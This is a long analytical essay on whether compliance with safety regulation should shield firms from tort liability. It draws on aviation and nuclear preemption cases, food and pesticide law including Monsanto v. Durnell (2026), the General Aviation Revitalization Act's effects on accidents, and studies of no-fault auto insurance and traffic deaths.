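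Under *Abdullah*, an airline can obey every specific federal rule about turbulence and still lose, because federal rules also include a general ban on operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner that endangers people or property. Where no specific rule covers what the crew did, the jury applies that ban. *Abdullah* mainly replaces up to 50 state standards with one federal standard, which still resembles ordinary negligence.

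*Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) concerned a small Cessna that crashed soon after takeoff in North Carolina in 2005, killing its pilot, David Sikkelee. His widow blamed the design of the engine's carburettor. The trial judge, following *Abdullah*, took the federal standard of care from the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the engine's design, known as a type certificate. Since the engine had one, most of her claims failed.

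The Third Circuit reversed. It limited *Abdullah* to the operation of aircraft and held that state product liability law applies to their design. The certification rules set out what a manufacturer must prove to get a certificate, but the court did not consider them a general standard of care. It also relied on a 1994 statute that bars many suits over older aircraft. That statute would have had little purpose if certification already barred those suits. In 2018, the court rejected the manufacturer's remaining argument, that it couldn't have changed an approved design without the agency's permission. The manufacturer had not shown that the agency would have refused.

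Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for reducing liability depends on a regulator that examines each design, as in aircraft certification. Under *Sikkelee*, however, an approved aircraft engine gets no special protection, which is almost the reverse of what their model of mistaken verdicts would suggest. The decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, although other courts may follow it.

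### Nuclear power: a state jury and a federal dose limit

Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, plutonium contaminated her and her flat, and she died in a car crash a few days later. Her father sued the company over the contamination. Federal investigators had found little wrong with its conduct in the incident beyond poor record-keeping, though other evidence at the trial pointed to violations. The jury awarded about $500,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

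In 1983, the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it voted five to four to uphold a state's power to impose $10 million in punitive damages for unsafe practices, even though such a penalty looks a lot like regulation. Rose-Ackerman stresses the Court's reasoning that federal law provided no compensation and that Congress would not have silently removed every remedy for people injured by illegal conduct. The majority admitted that its conclusion was in tension with exclusive federal regulation, but thought Congress had accepted that tension.

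Congress narrowed that ruling in 1988 by amending the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. Under the version in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, courts may not award punitive damages against anyone the United States must indemnify for the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission indemnifies a plant only if its required insurance is below $560 million. Large power reactors must carry far more, so the ban as worded mostly protects government contractors and smaller reactors.

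The 1988 amendments also allowed defendants to move pending nuclear cases from state to federal court. These included suits by some 2,000 people who claimed that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had made them ill. The Third Circuit ruled in 1991 and 1995 that federal law alone determines the plant owner's duty of care, and that this duty was to keep radiation at the edge of the plant within federal limits. At the time, these limits included a radiation dose of half a rem a year for a person outside the plant. If releases stayed below the limits, the owner had breached no duty, even if it had run the reactor carelessly.

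Another federal rule required plants to keep releases as low as was reasonably achievable, and the plaintiffs wanted the duty to include that rule too. The court refused because each jury would then decide for itself how much radiation was acceptable. Under the Three Mile Island decisions, juries therefore had to apply a numerical limit, whereas *Abdullah* let them apply a general federal ban on carelessness.

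To show a breach, the plaintiffs had to prove only that the plant had exceeded the limit at the boundary, not that they were personally exposed to more than the limit. They also had to prove that radiation caused their illnesses. The cases eventually failed for lack of evidence on that point, so the ruling on the duty of care didn't decide who won.

A much larger accident would come under different rules. If the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims can enforce terms in the defendants' insurance policies and indemnity agreements that bar the defendants from arguing that they were not at fault, so compliance with the dose limits would be irrelevant. The Commission declined to make that declaration for Three Mile Island. As written, American nuclear law thus gives plants a near-complete compliance defence for small releases and none for accidents declared extraordinary.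 This roughly fits the economic models, which also support treating small leaks and catastrophes differently.

### Food: a clean inspection is no defence

Federal law bans the sale of adulterated food, which includes food containing a harmful substance that may make people ill and food prepared in unsanitary conditions where it may become contaminated. Rose-Ackerman says federal courts treat the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as setting minimum standards that do not block tort suits, although the decision she cites concerned a vaccine.

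Suppose a factory that washes and bags lettuce passes every inspection and tests as often as its safety plan requires, but one bag contains dangerous bacteria. Like the loosely crimped brake hose, the bag differs from the product the factory intended to make, so in most states the seller is strictly liable. A customer who becomes ill must prove that the lettuce carried the bacteria and that they caused her illness, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The inspection record is not a defense to her claim.

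The Department of Agriculture has treated ground beef containing the O157:H7 strain of *E. coli* as adulterated since 1994, but it has generally not treated raw chicken containing *Salmonella* this way, because ordinary cooking kills the bacteria. A company that sold chicken contaminated with *Salmonella* may therefore have broken no rule. The victim can still sue under strict liability, but the company can argue that customers expect to cook chicken properly, and that argument can defeat the claim.

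Claims about food labels face a different obstacle, because the federal statutes on meat, poultry and eggs and the rules on nutrition labelling all have express preemption clauses for labels. A shopper who argues that a package of meat needed a stronger warning than the one on its approved label is therefore in a weaker position than one who argues that the meat was contaminated.

### Pesticide labels and the 2026 decision

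The U.S. Supreme Court examined a clause of this type in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and had never required a cancer warning.

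The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Brett Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, reasoned that a tort duty to warn counts as a state requirement, and that once the EPA has approved a pesticide's label, the manufacturer must use it until the agency approves or orders a change. He concluded that a duty to add a cancer warning differs from what federal law requires, so the claim fails.

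Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Neil Gorsuch, disagreed with the majority about what the federal requirement is. The statute bans "misbranded" pesticides, including any whose label lacks a warning necessary to protect health. In Jackson's view, Missouri's duty to warn only repeats that ban. The statute also treats registration as prima facie evidence of compliance, which the other side may rebut. She pointed out that the EPA had once penalised Monsanto for misbranding over a Roundup label the agency had approved. She also noted that the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without its prior approval at least six times. The majority replied that the provision on prima facie evidence applies to the EPA's enforcement actions, not to state lawsuits.

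The decision changed the law on pesticides more than it changed the Court's general approach. The majority relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which read a nearly identical clause on medical devices the same way. It expressly declined to consider implied preemption, so *Geier* and *Williamson* remain the leading cases for cars. Nothing in the majority's reasoning about pesticides corresponds to the vehicle safety statute's savings clause. But nearly all the lower courts that had considered the Roundup argument had rejected it, and the opinion lists the food statutes among those with similar clauses. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that experts expected a ruling for the company to narrow its liability in tens of thousands of cases.

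Some claims survive the ruling. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS*, a summary for companies, notes that the Court didn't address claims about anything other than the label, and that states may still ban a pesticide outright. It also suggests that preemption may depend on whether the EPA evaluated the specific risk. The seven-vote majority may not hold in other disputes, because Clarence Thomas, who joined it, wrote separately that he doubts whether an agency's action can displace state law at all. That doubt would count against preemption like that in *Geier*, which depends on an agency's plans.

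### Should compliance be enough?

Supporters of a compliance defence usually argue first that regulators have more expertise than juries. The EPA's staff reviewed studies of glyphosate for decades, while a jury hears from a few experts over a few days. A jury also sees the person who was hurt but not the people who benefited from the product. Monsanto's lawyer told the justices that a single Missouri jury shouldn't second-guess the agency.

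Uniformity matters most for labels and other features that a company can't easily vary from state to state. *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*, a Capital Press report on an earlier Roundup case, describes manufacturers' argument that juries could in effect write different labels for 50 states. The manufacturers also argued that unwarranted warnings do harm, because users who see too many warnings may ignore the important ones.

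There is also an argument from fairness. The *Durnell* majority objected to punishing a company for using a label that the government had ordered it to use. Under European Union law, a producer isn't liable if the defect results from compliance with mandatory rules. This defence protects a company that the law forced to make a defective product, but not one that merely met a minimum standard.

The evidence for the argument from innovation is weaker. Bayer, which owns Monsanto, welcomed *Durnell* as giving innovators the clarity they need, but it had a lot of money at stake. Rose-Ackerman cites a study in which research and development rose with expected liability when liability was low to moderate, and fell only when it was very high. One explanation for the rise is that companies invest in making their products safer.

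The usual reply to these arguments is that the standard may be old or low. The best standard also depends on whether firms that meet it can still be held liable. In the middle row of Shavell's example, where firms have $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability was $76, and the average total cost per firm was $96.04. If a legislature then made compliance a full defence and the regulator left the standard alone, every firm would spend exactly $76. The average cost would rise to about $103.50, well above the $96.12 that a regulator could achieve without lawsuits by setting the right standard. A compliance defence is therefore most dangerous when legislators attach it to standards that regulators wrote as minimums. The Restatement's conditions and the Texas exception for inadequate standards both reduce that danger, but they also bring back some of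 the uncertainty the defence was meant to remove.

Agencies can be slow to correct even a carefully considered standard. The *Durnell* majority thought the pesticide statute addressed this problem because manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone may petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. In one such challenge, a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate in 2022, but the approved label, which had no cancer warning, stayed in force.

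The agency may also know less than the company. A compliance defence with an exception for withheld information, as in Texas, gives companies a reason to tell the regulator what they know. *Durnell* may have a similar effect if preemption depends on the EPA having evaluated the risk. The National Law Review's summary advises companies to keep a strong record before the agency. But victims may struggle to use such exceptions. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that victims can't sue under state law for fraud on the Food and Drug Administration, because punishing such fraud is the agency's job. A victim may then need the agency to admit that a company deceived it before an exception applies.

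Rose-Ackerman thinks lawsuits should punish only violations of the federal standard. She praises a 1993 decision about an exploding can of paint thinner, in which the court barred the claim that a lawful label should have been stronger but would have allowed a claim that the label broke federal rules. By her test, *Durnell* was decided correctly. But Durnell recovers nothing on his failure-to-warn claim, and Rose-Ackerman accepts that denying compensation to innocent victims may be unjust. The pesticide statute has no public compensation scheme of the kind she suggests.

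### The law on paper and what companies do

Statutes and rulings show what a company stands to lose if it does only the minimum, assuming that its managers know the law and that victims sue. They are good evidence of incentives, but they don't show whether anyone responded to them. *Geier* was decided in 2000, after Congress had already made airbags compulsory in new cars, so the ruling can't have influenced Honda's decision to leave an airbag out of the 1987 model involved in the case.

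Companies also have to act while the law is unsettled. In 2022, government lawyers told the Supreme Court that federal law did not prevent states from requiring cancer warnings on pesticides, and the Court left a $25 million verdict against Monsanto in place. By late 2025, the government was supporting Monsanto, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Solicitor General Urges Review of FIFRA Preemption* (2025). A manufacturer choosing a label between those dates faced something like the uncertainty in Kolstad and colleagues' model, which may lead firms to take too little care or too much.

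*Durnell* held that federal law barred this kind of claim, but Monsanto had already phased glyphosate out of the Roundup it sold for home use. Bayer said in 2021 that it was making the change to manage litigation risk, not because of any safety concern. The threat of lawsuits changed a product even though the main legal theory behind them later failed. Whether the change made anyone safer depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer and how safe the replacements are, which statutes and court rulings can't settle.

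## Aviation: a natural experiment in ending manufacturers' liability

In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old, but left the federal safety rules for those aircraft in place. This allows a rough comparison between regulation with tort liability and regulation alone, which is the comparison that matters most here. The law applied to general aviation, which is all civil flying except by the airlines. Single-engine propeller planes make up about 70% of the fleet, and the rest includes medical helicopters and corporate jets.

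### Close regulation and rising claims

Few products face as much regulation as a small aircraft. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design, the manufacturing process and the manufacturer's plan for quality control, and that each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. A mechanic must inspect the aircraft every year, and also every 100 flight hours if it flies commercially. By the age of 18, a typical plane has also had one to three engine overhauls. If a dangerous fault appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which may require a new part, more frequent inspections or a lower top speed. Owners may not fly the affected aircraft unless they follow the directive.

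None of this protected manufacturers from lawsuits. Courts across the country adopted strict product liability in the 1960s and 1970s, and the industry's payments for liability claims rose from $24 million in 1977 to more than $200 million in 1985, according to the magazine article *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022). Rodriguez reports the same increase, but between 1978 and 1992. The earlier dates fit better with *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), which found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, enough to turn $24 million into $210 million.

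Victims could sue manufacturers over any aircraft still flying. One suit against Cessna, the largest maker of piston-engined planes until the mid-1980s, involved a 47-year-old aircraft. Beech, another of the three main manufacturers, studied 203 crashes of its planes over four years. Federal investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture, yet they cost the company an average of $530,000 each. *Waypoints looking back*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes a crash by a Cessna pilot whose blood alcohol was five times the legal limit for flying. The plaintiffs sought $4.5 million from Cessna and its suppliers and settled for $50,000 after four years of litigation.

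### Why sales collapsed

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Cessna's chairman said unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason his company had closed its single-engine production lines.

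Manufacturers claimed that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the cost of each new plane. In *Rhetoric and Reality*, Tarry and Truitt (1995) use an invented example to show how manufacturers got such figures. A company has 100,000 planes in service, pays $20 million a year for liability insurance, and sells 200 new planes. Dividing $20 million by 200 gives $100,000 per plane, although nearly all the risk comes from planes sold long ago. If the company had sold 2,000 planes, the figure would have been about $10,000. Falling sales therefore raised the claimed liability cost per plane, whatever caused sales to fall.

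Claims over planes already sold are also a weak reason to stop production, because a manufacturer has to pay them whether or not it builds more. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits during the eight years it built no piston-engined planes. Such costs can drain a company's cash and frighten its lenders, but when it decides whether to build another plane, it should count only the claims that plane might bring.

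The timing doesn't fit the manufacturers' account very well either. Works in Progress notes that shipments fell sharply from 1980, after the 1979 oil shock and during a recession, but insurance costs didn't jump until several years later. Sales of other expensive, fuel-hungry luxuries fell too, with consumer spending on private boats dropping 66% between 1979 and 1982 and shipments of recreational vehicles dropping 75% between 1978 and 1980. Manufacturers had also built so many planes in the late 1970s that buyers could soon find cheap used ones, and Congress removed tax breaks that had favoured new ones.

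Liability probably explains little of the first fall in sales and more of the failure to recover. Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress limited its liability, and four months after the Act became law, it decided to build a new factory. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, though that was still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. The experts GAO consulted rated the Act as the main cause of the rebound, ahead of the strong economy and a new market in shared ownership of business aircraft. However, the average price of a new piston-engined plane rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. If liability had been adding $70,000 or more to each plane, the price should have fallen.

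### The 18-year limit

The General Aviation Revitalization Act is a statute of repose, a law that ends liability a fixed number of years after a product is delivered, in this case 18. It covers aircraft with seats for fewer than 20 passengers, unless they were flying a scheduled passenger service at the time of the accident. The 18 years begin when the manufacturer delivers the plane to its first buyer or to a dealer. A new part has its own 18-year period, so if a fuel pump fails two years after a mechanic fits it to a 30-year-old plane, victims can still sue the pump's maker.

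Victims can sue over an older aircraft in four situations:

- The manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA or withheld information that it had to report. In one case, Bell Helicopter had asked the FAA to approve longer intervals between maintenance of a tail rotor part without disclosing at least five military crashes caused by the same part. When a 22-year-old Bell helicopter crashed in 1998, a California appeals court refused to dismiss the victims' suit.
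- The victim was aboard for emergency medical treatment.
- The victim was not aboard, for example someone on the ground.
- The manufacturer gave a written warranty for longer than 18 years.

Rodriguez describes the exceptions for patients and people on the ground as political concessions. Pilots had agreed to give up their own right to sue, but these people had not. The pilots' association told Congress that 92% of pilots supported the Act. Its lawyer said of the likely victims that "There are no strangers, no fare-paying passengers." That is true of a pilot flying with friends or family, but the Act also covers charter and sightseeing flights, whose passengers pay and never agreed to give up their right to sue.

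### What owners did when they could no longer sue

Shavell's basic model is about the care that firms take. In flying, the owner's care matters as well, since more than two-thirds of general aviation accidents involve pilot error. Suppose the manufacturer spends *q* on safe design and the owner spends *e* on maintenance and careful flying. The chance of an accident, *p*(*q*, *e*), falls as either of them spends more. An accident causes a loss *L*, and the law makes the manufacturer pay a share *s* of it. The manufacturer then minimises

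*q* + *p*(*q*, *e*) · *s* · *L*,

while the owner minimises

*e* + *p*(*q*, *e*) · (1 − *s*) · *L*.

The manufacturer and the owner will each spend the right amount on safety, given what the other does, only if each bears the whole loss, and no value of *s* can achieve that. If the manufacturer pays for everything, the owner's moral hazard is greatest. A change in the law normally affects both parties at once, and accident figures alone can't separate the two effects.

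The Act made it possible to separate liability's effect on owners and pilots from its effect on manufacturers. When a plane turned 18, its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer, which had settled the design many years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this to estimate the effect on owners and pilots. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a Marginal Revolution post about the published article, Tabarrok estimates that losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

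An earlier version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), explains the method in detail. Helland and Tabarrok combined the federal aircraft register with accident records from 1982 to 2003. They sampled 10,000 aircraft that had had an accident and 10,000 that hadn't, and weighted the two groups to match the whole fleet. They compared the change in accidents after 1994 among aircraft over 18 years old with the change among younger ones, allowing for the model, the year of manufacture, the calendar year and the gradual effects of age.

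In Helland and Tabarrok's preferred estimate, the Act reduced a plane's chance of an accident in a given year by 11.2%, from a base of about 0.74%. (Their paper also gives a figure of 38%, from a first calculation on yearly averages that they call "back of the envelope".) Using only the years after 1994, when manufacturers' liability ended for each plane as it turned 18, they found a fall of 11.6%. When they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the real law was responsible.

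Judging by the standard error of the 11.2% estimate, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 23%. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of 16%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the fall might have been due to chance.

All these figures count accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so part of the fall may reflect less flying. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5% as manufacturers' liability for their models ended. Average hours flown may have fallen too, but the evidence for that is weak. The share of flying done at night, when flying is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from an average of 13%, which is a surprisingly large response to losing a right to sue. The survey behind these figures covered only two years after the Act and didn't record the ages of individual planes.

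To study precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators attributed only to the weather. Careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have such accidents, so the planes involved should resemble the fleet as a whole. Among older planes in these accidents, seat belt use was 5 percentage points higher after the Act, the share with a flight plan was 13 points higher, and the share inspected within the past year was 14 points higher. But these estimates don't control for the calendar year. If pilots of all planes became more likely to wear seat belts in the late 1990s, that increase would be wrongly attributed to the Act. With a control for the year, a combined measure of precautions rose by about 10% in the weather accidents, but only by 1 or 2% across all accidents.

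It's also unclear which accidents became rarer. In the working paper, only minor ones did, and they almost vanished, but Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on this result. Tabarrok's post reports that in the published article, accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure became rarer, both minor and major. The working paper's estimate that the Act would prevent about 58 deaths a year assumes that deaths fall in line with accidents, but if the Act prevented only minor accidents, it saved few lives.

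More careful mechanics might also explain some of the improvement, even if owners behaved exactly as before. Rodriguez reports that plaintiffs' lawyers turned to maintenance shops and flying schools after the Act, and that insurance premiums tripled for some of these businesses. The published finding about accidents without mechanical failure counts against this explanation, since better maintenance wouldn't prevent such accidents.

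The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that some owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue. It can't show whether the Act lowered *T*, because Helland and Tabarrok couldn't estimate the cost of the extra precautions, including the value of flights that owners gave up. But they point out that pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, which suggests pilots expected to gain from it overall.

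The study also doesn't measure the effect of liability on design. Manufacturers designed the older planes expecting to be liable for them indefinitely. Helland and Tabarrok suggest that the Act may therefore have produced close to ideal care for much of the existing fleet, because manufacturers faced full liability when they designed the planes and owners faced the full loss when they flew them. This doesn't hold for later models, whose manufacturers knew at the design stage that their liability would end. The loss of incentive to design safely may be modest, though, because companies care less about distant costs. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar of damages due in 20 years costs a manufacturer only 26 cents today.

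### Older planes and better engineering

Nelson and Drews argue that liability costs raised the price of new planes and reduced sales by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and more deaths.

These percentages compare the actual accident rate with the rate that a younger fleet would have had. The actual rate fell over most of the period, from about 10 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about seven in 1998, according to GAO. If ageing had raised the 1998 rate by 30%, a younger fleet would have had a rate of about 5.4.

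Schwartzstein and Shleifer worried that mistaken verdicts would keep useful products off the market. Aviation would be an especially bad case, since new planes were safer than the old ones people kept flying. But Nelson and Drews attribute the whole collapse in sales to liability, which is hard to accept given the evidence on timing. If the recession, the tax changes and the glut of used planes caused half of the fleet's ageing, liability would be responsible for only about half of the extra accidents.

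Liability also changed how engineers worked, even though the FAA already checks every design. In *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, a chapter in a National Academy of Engineering volume, Peterman (1994) reports that engineers paid more attention to how each part might fail, what would happen next, and how to protect people in a crash. He also says that engineers who had gone through depositions and cross-examination became better at their work. These concessions are more believable because Peterman is otherwise hostile to product liability. But he concludes that "little if any" of the improvement in safety came from litigation, and he gives no accident data to support either point.

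He also reports that preparing documents for lawsuits sometimes took 20% of engineering staff time. For one company's line of engines, outside litigation expenses and losses between 1982 and 1992 averaged 51% of what it spent on engineering. Some manufacturers' manuals had explained how a pilot without instrument training could get out of cloud, but the manufacturers removed this advice after lawyers argued that it might encourage such pilots to fly into cloud.

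Fear of lawsuits can even discourage a safer design, because an improvement may look like an admission that the old design was faulty. Unison Industries made magnetos, an old but reliable type of engine ignition. A company executive told Congress that Unison had held back a better electronic system because it would have cast doubt on its existing products. After the Act passed, the company spent $3 million developing electronic ignition for small planes. Like most evidence about innovation in this dispute, this account comes from a company that wanted less liability.

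The V-tail Bonanza is the best example on the other side. Beech introduced this popular plane in 1947, with two tail surfaces in a V. According to Tarry and Truitt, about 250 of them broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. A federal study found that a version with a conventional tail broke up less than one-twentieth as often. A government investigator recommended a redesign in 1956, and another asked for new tests in 1958. An internal Beech study that year found that a conventional tail would cost an extra $1,047 per plane. Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast, and it won every lawsuit until 1985, when an Alabama jury found that the tail design had caused the death of the pilot Joseph Beyer. The company corrected the tail only after that verdict and the crash of a well-known Bonanza owner.

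Tarry and Truitt took much of this account from an article in a trial lawyers' magazine, though it quotes the investigators' memos directly. If the account is accurate, a certified design stayed dangerous for about 30 years, and lawsuits helped, very slowly, to get it fixed. Beyer's plane was 23 years old when it crashed, so the Act's 18-year limit would have barred his family's suit unless they could show that Beech had misled the regulator. Rodriguez thinks they could have. The Act relies heavily on that exception, because a serious design fault can take more than 18 years to come to light.

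### Passengers who can't take precautions

An airline passenger can fasten a seat belt but can't inspect the engine, train the crew or decide whether to fly through a storm. Her right to damages creates little moral hazard, because she could do little more to protect herself without it. In the model above, her *e* can barely change. Making her bear the loss would therefore weaken the airline's or manufacturer's incentive to take care without strengthening anyone else's.

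The law on international flights puts most of the loss on the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, an airline is strictly liable if an accident kills or injures a passenger who is on board, boarding or disembarking. Since 28 December 2024, strict liability has covered proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000), a unit of account based on several currencies. Above that threshold, the airline is still liable unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. The convention rules out punitive damages and lets the airline pay less if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury. An airline that has paid can still try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

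This arrangement suits a business in which the airline, rather than its customers, controls nearly all the precautions. GAO put general aviation's accident rate at about 24 times that of scheduled airlines, but the two also differ in their pilots, aircraft and operating rules, so the gap doesn't show that the arrangement works.

A customer on a sightseeing flight has as little control over the plane as an airline passenger but lacks most of the legal protection. If she is injured because the original wing design of a 25-year-old plane was defective, the Act normally bars her from suing the manufacturer. The Montreal Convention doesn't apply to purely domestic flights, so she can usually recover money from the operator only by proving that it was careless.

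## Driving: statistical comparisons of liability and safety rules

Unlike airline passengers, drivers control many of the precautions against an accident, and they can hurt other people as well as themselves. Traffic laws, licensing and compulsory insurance apply to drivers before a crash, and negligence law applies afterwards. Carmakers are separately subject to federal standards and recalls, as well as product liability.

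The statistical evidence is much better for drivers than for carmakers. In the 1970s, about a third of American states cut back drivers' liability while the rest kept it, and all states continued to enforce their traffic laws. Comparing the two groups is a way to test whether liability makes driving safer than regulation alone does.

### No-fault insurance

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured driver has to show that someone else's carelessness caused the crash. Under no-fault insurance, her own insurer pays her medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whoever was to blame, and she gives up the right to sue over minor injuries. Massachusetts adopted the first American scheme in 1971, and 15 more states had followed by 1976, mainly because the tort system had become expensive to run.

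She can still sue if her injury passes a threshold, which some states set as an amount of medical expenses and others as a description of how serious the injury must be. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that even modest thresholds halved the number of people who successfully claimed against another driver. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, 70% of accident victims in no-fault states had no right to make a tort claim. The share ranged from 48% in Massachusetts to 79% in Hawaii.

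No-fault could increase deaths even though lawsuits over the worst injuries remained possible, because careful driving reduces the risk of both minor and fatal crashes. A driver who slows down in the rain for fear of being sued over a sprained neck is also less likely to kill someone. If no-fault removes that fear, he might not slow down.

There are also reasons to expect little or no effect. A careless driver risks his own life, and if he has liability insurance, his insurer pays the damages anyway. Uninsured drivers might even become more careful, because no-fault makes it harder for them to get compensation when someone else hits them.

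### Whether deaths rose

Landes (1982), in *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents*, concluded that no-fault insurance had increased fatal accidents. Her estimates ranged from 2% to 14%, with the largest increases in the states that restricted lawsuits most. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected in *Re-Analysis of the Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Fatal Crashes* (1986) that Landes had left out changes in speed limits, drinking ages, motorcycle helmet laws and car size. When they reran her analysis with more years of data, the increase disappeared.

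In a simpler Department of Transportation study, *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates*, Gallo (1984) added up each no-fault state's fatal accident rates for the four years before the law and the four years after. He then compared the change with the average change over the same years in the 34 states that had kept the tort system. The changes in the two groups differed by less than 1%.

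Later studies used longer periods and more controls but still disagreed. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found higher fatal accident rates under no-fault. *Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) found no effect on fatal accidents, accidents in general or driver negligence. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003 working paper; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, 2004) found an increase in deaths under no-fault.

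| Study | Years of data | Effect of no-fault on deaths or fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Gallo | 1967–81 | None measurable |
| Loughran | 1967–89 | None |
| Cummins and colleagues | 1968–94 | About 7% to 14% more |
| Cohen and Dehejia | 1970–98 | About 6% more by their own reckoning, possibly 12% |

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Gallo's test could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 7%. His figures are consistent with anything from about 5% fewer fatal accidents under no-fault to about 6% more, so they don't rule out an increase as large as the one Cohen and Dehejia report.

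His results for individual states show why the range is so wide. In Massachusetts, the fatal accident rate fell by about 10% after no-fault, against about 24% in the tort states. In Georgia, it fell by about 34%, against about 20% in the tort states. Taken alone, the two states would support opposite conclusions about whether no-fault increases road deaths. Several tort states also departed sharply from the tort average, although they had not changed their liability laws. Other influences on road deaths were evidently large, and 16 states are too few to average them out.

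The no-fault states also differed from the tort states to begin with. Their fatal accident rate was about 15% lower between 1982 and 1994, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They had less speeding, less drinking, less driving on dangerous rural highways and better emergency services. A simple comparison of accident rates would therefore make no-fault look safe.

Economists deal with such differences by comparing each state with itself over time. They give each state its own baseline to remove the effects of features that stay the same, such as long rural roads, and adjust for each calendar year to remove the effects of nationwide events, such as an oil shock. They then compare the change in a state's death rate after it adopts no-fault with the change in other states.

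That method fails if something else changed in the no-fault states at about the same time. For example, if legislators adopted no-fault because accidents were getting worse, deaths might have kept rising under any law, and researchers would wrongly attribute the rise to no-fault. Cummins and colleagues tried to correct for this by first estimating how likely each state was to adopt no-fault, given its other characteristics. They still found an increase of 13–14% when they divided states into those with and without no-fault, and about 7% when they measured the share of claims that each law ruled out. Cohen and Dehejia checked for the same problem and found that recent changes in a state's road deaths did not help predict whether it would adopt no-fault.

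Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and compulsory insurance may also affect driving. Cohen and Dehejia tried to separate the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but ordinary tort law. They left out the "add-on" states, which gave victims no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits.

They put the resulting increase in deaths at about 6%. Their table of results suggests a larger increase. It shows no-fault adding 2.6 deaths a year per 100,000 people. An average state in their data had about 1,000 deaths a year among 4.7 million people, or roughly 21 per 100,000, so the increase would be about 12%. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper, gives about 10%.

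Cohen and Dehejia also found more deaths where the threshold for suing was higher. That supports their explanation, since a law that blocks more lawsuits ought to have a larger effect. But when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the estimated increase shrank by about 70% and could easily have been due to chance. They attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample, which explains why the estimate became less certain but not why it fell. It may have fallen because drivers adjusted slowly, or because the death rates of no-fault and tort states diverged over the decades for unrelated reasons.

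The dates of the studies give some support to the second possibility. In 2010, RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, a retrospective by a non-profit research organisation, found that no-fault and tort states had become more alike in their claims and litigation, which should have made any effect on driving harder to see. Yet apart from Landes, the studies that found an increase run well into the 1990s, while those that found none stop in the 1980s. Researchers can also easily trust their estimates too much when they compare states over long periods. Death rates change slowly, so 28 years of figures from Kansas contain much less information than 28 unrelated observations would.

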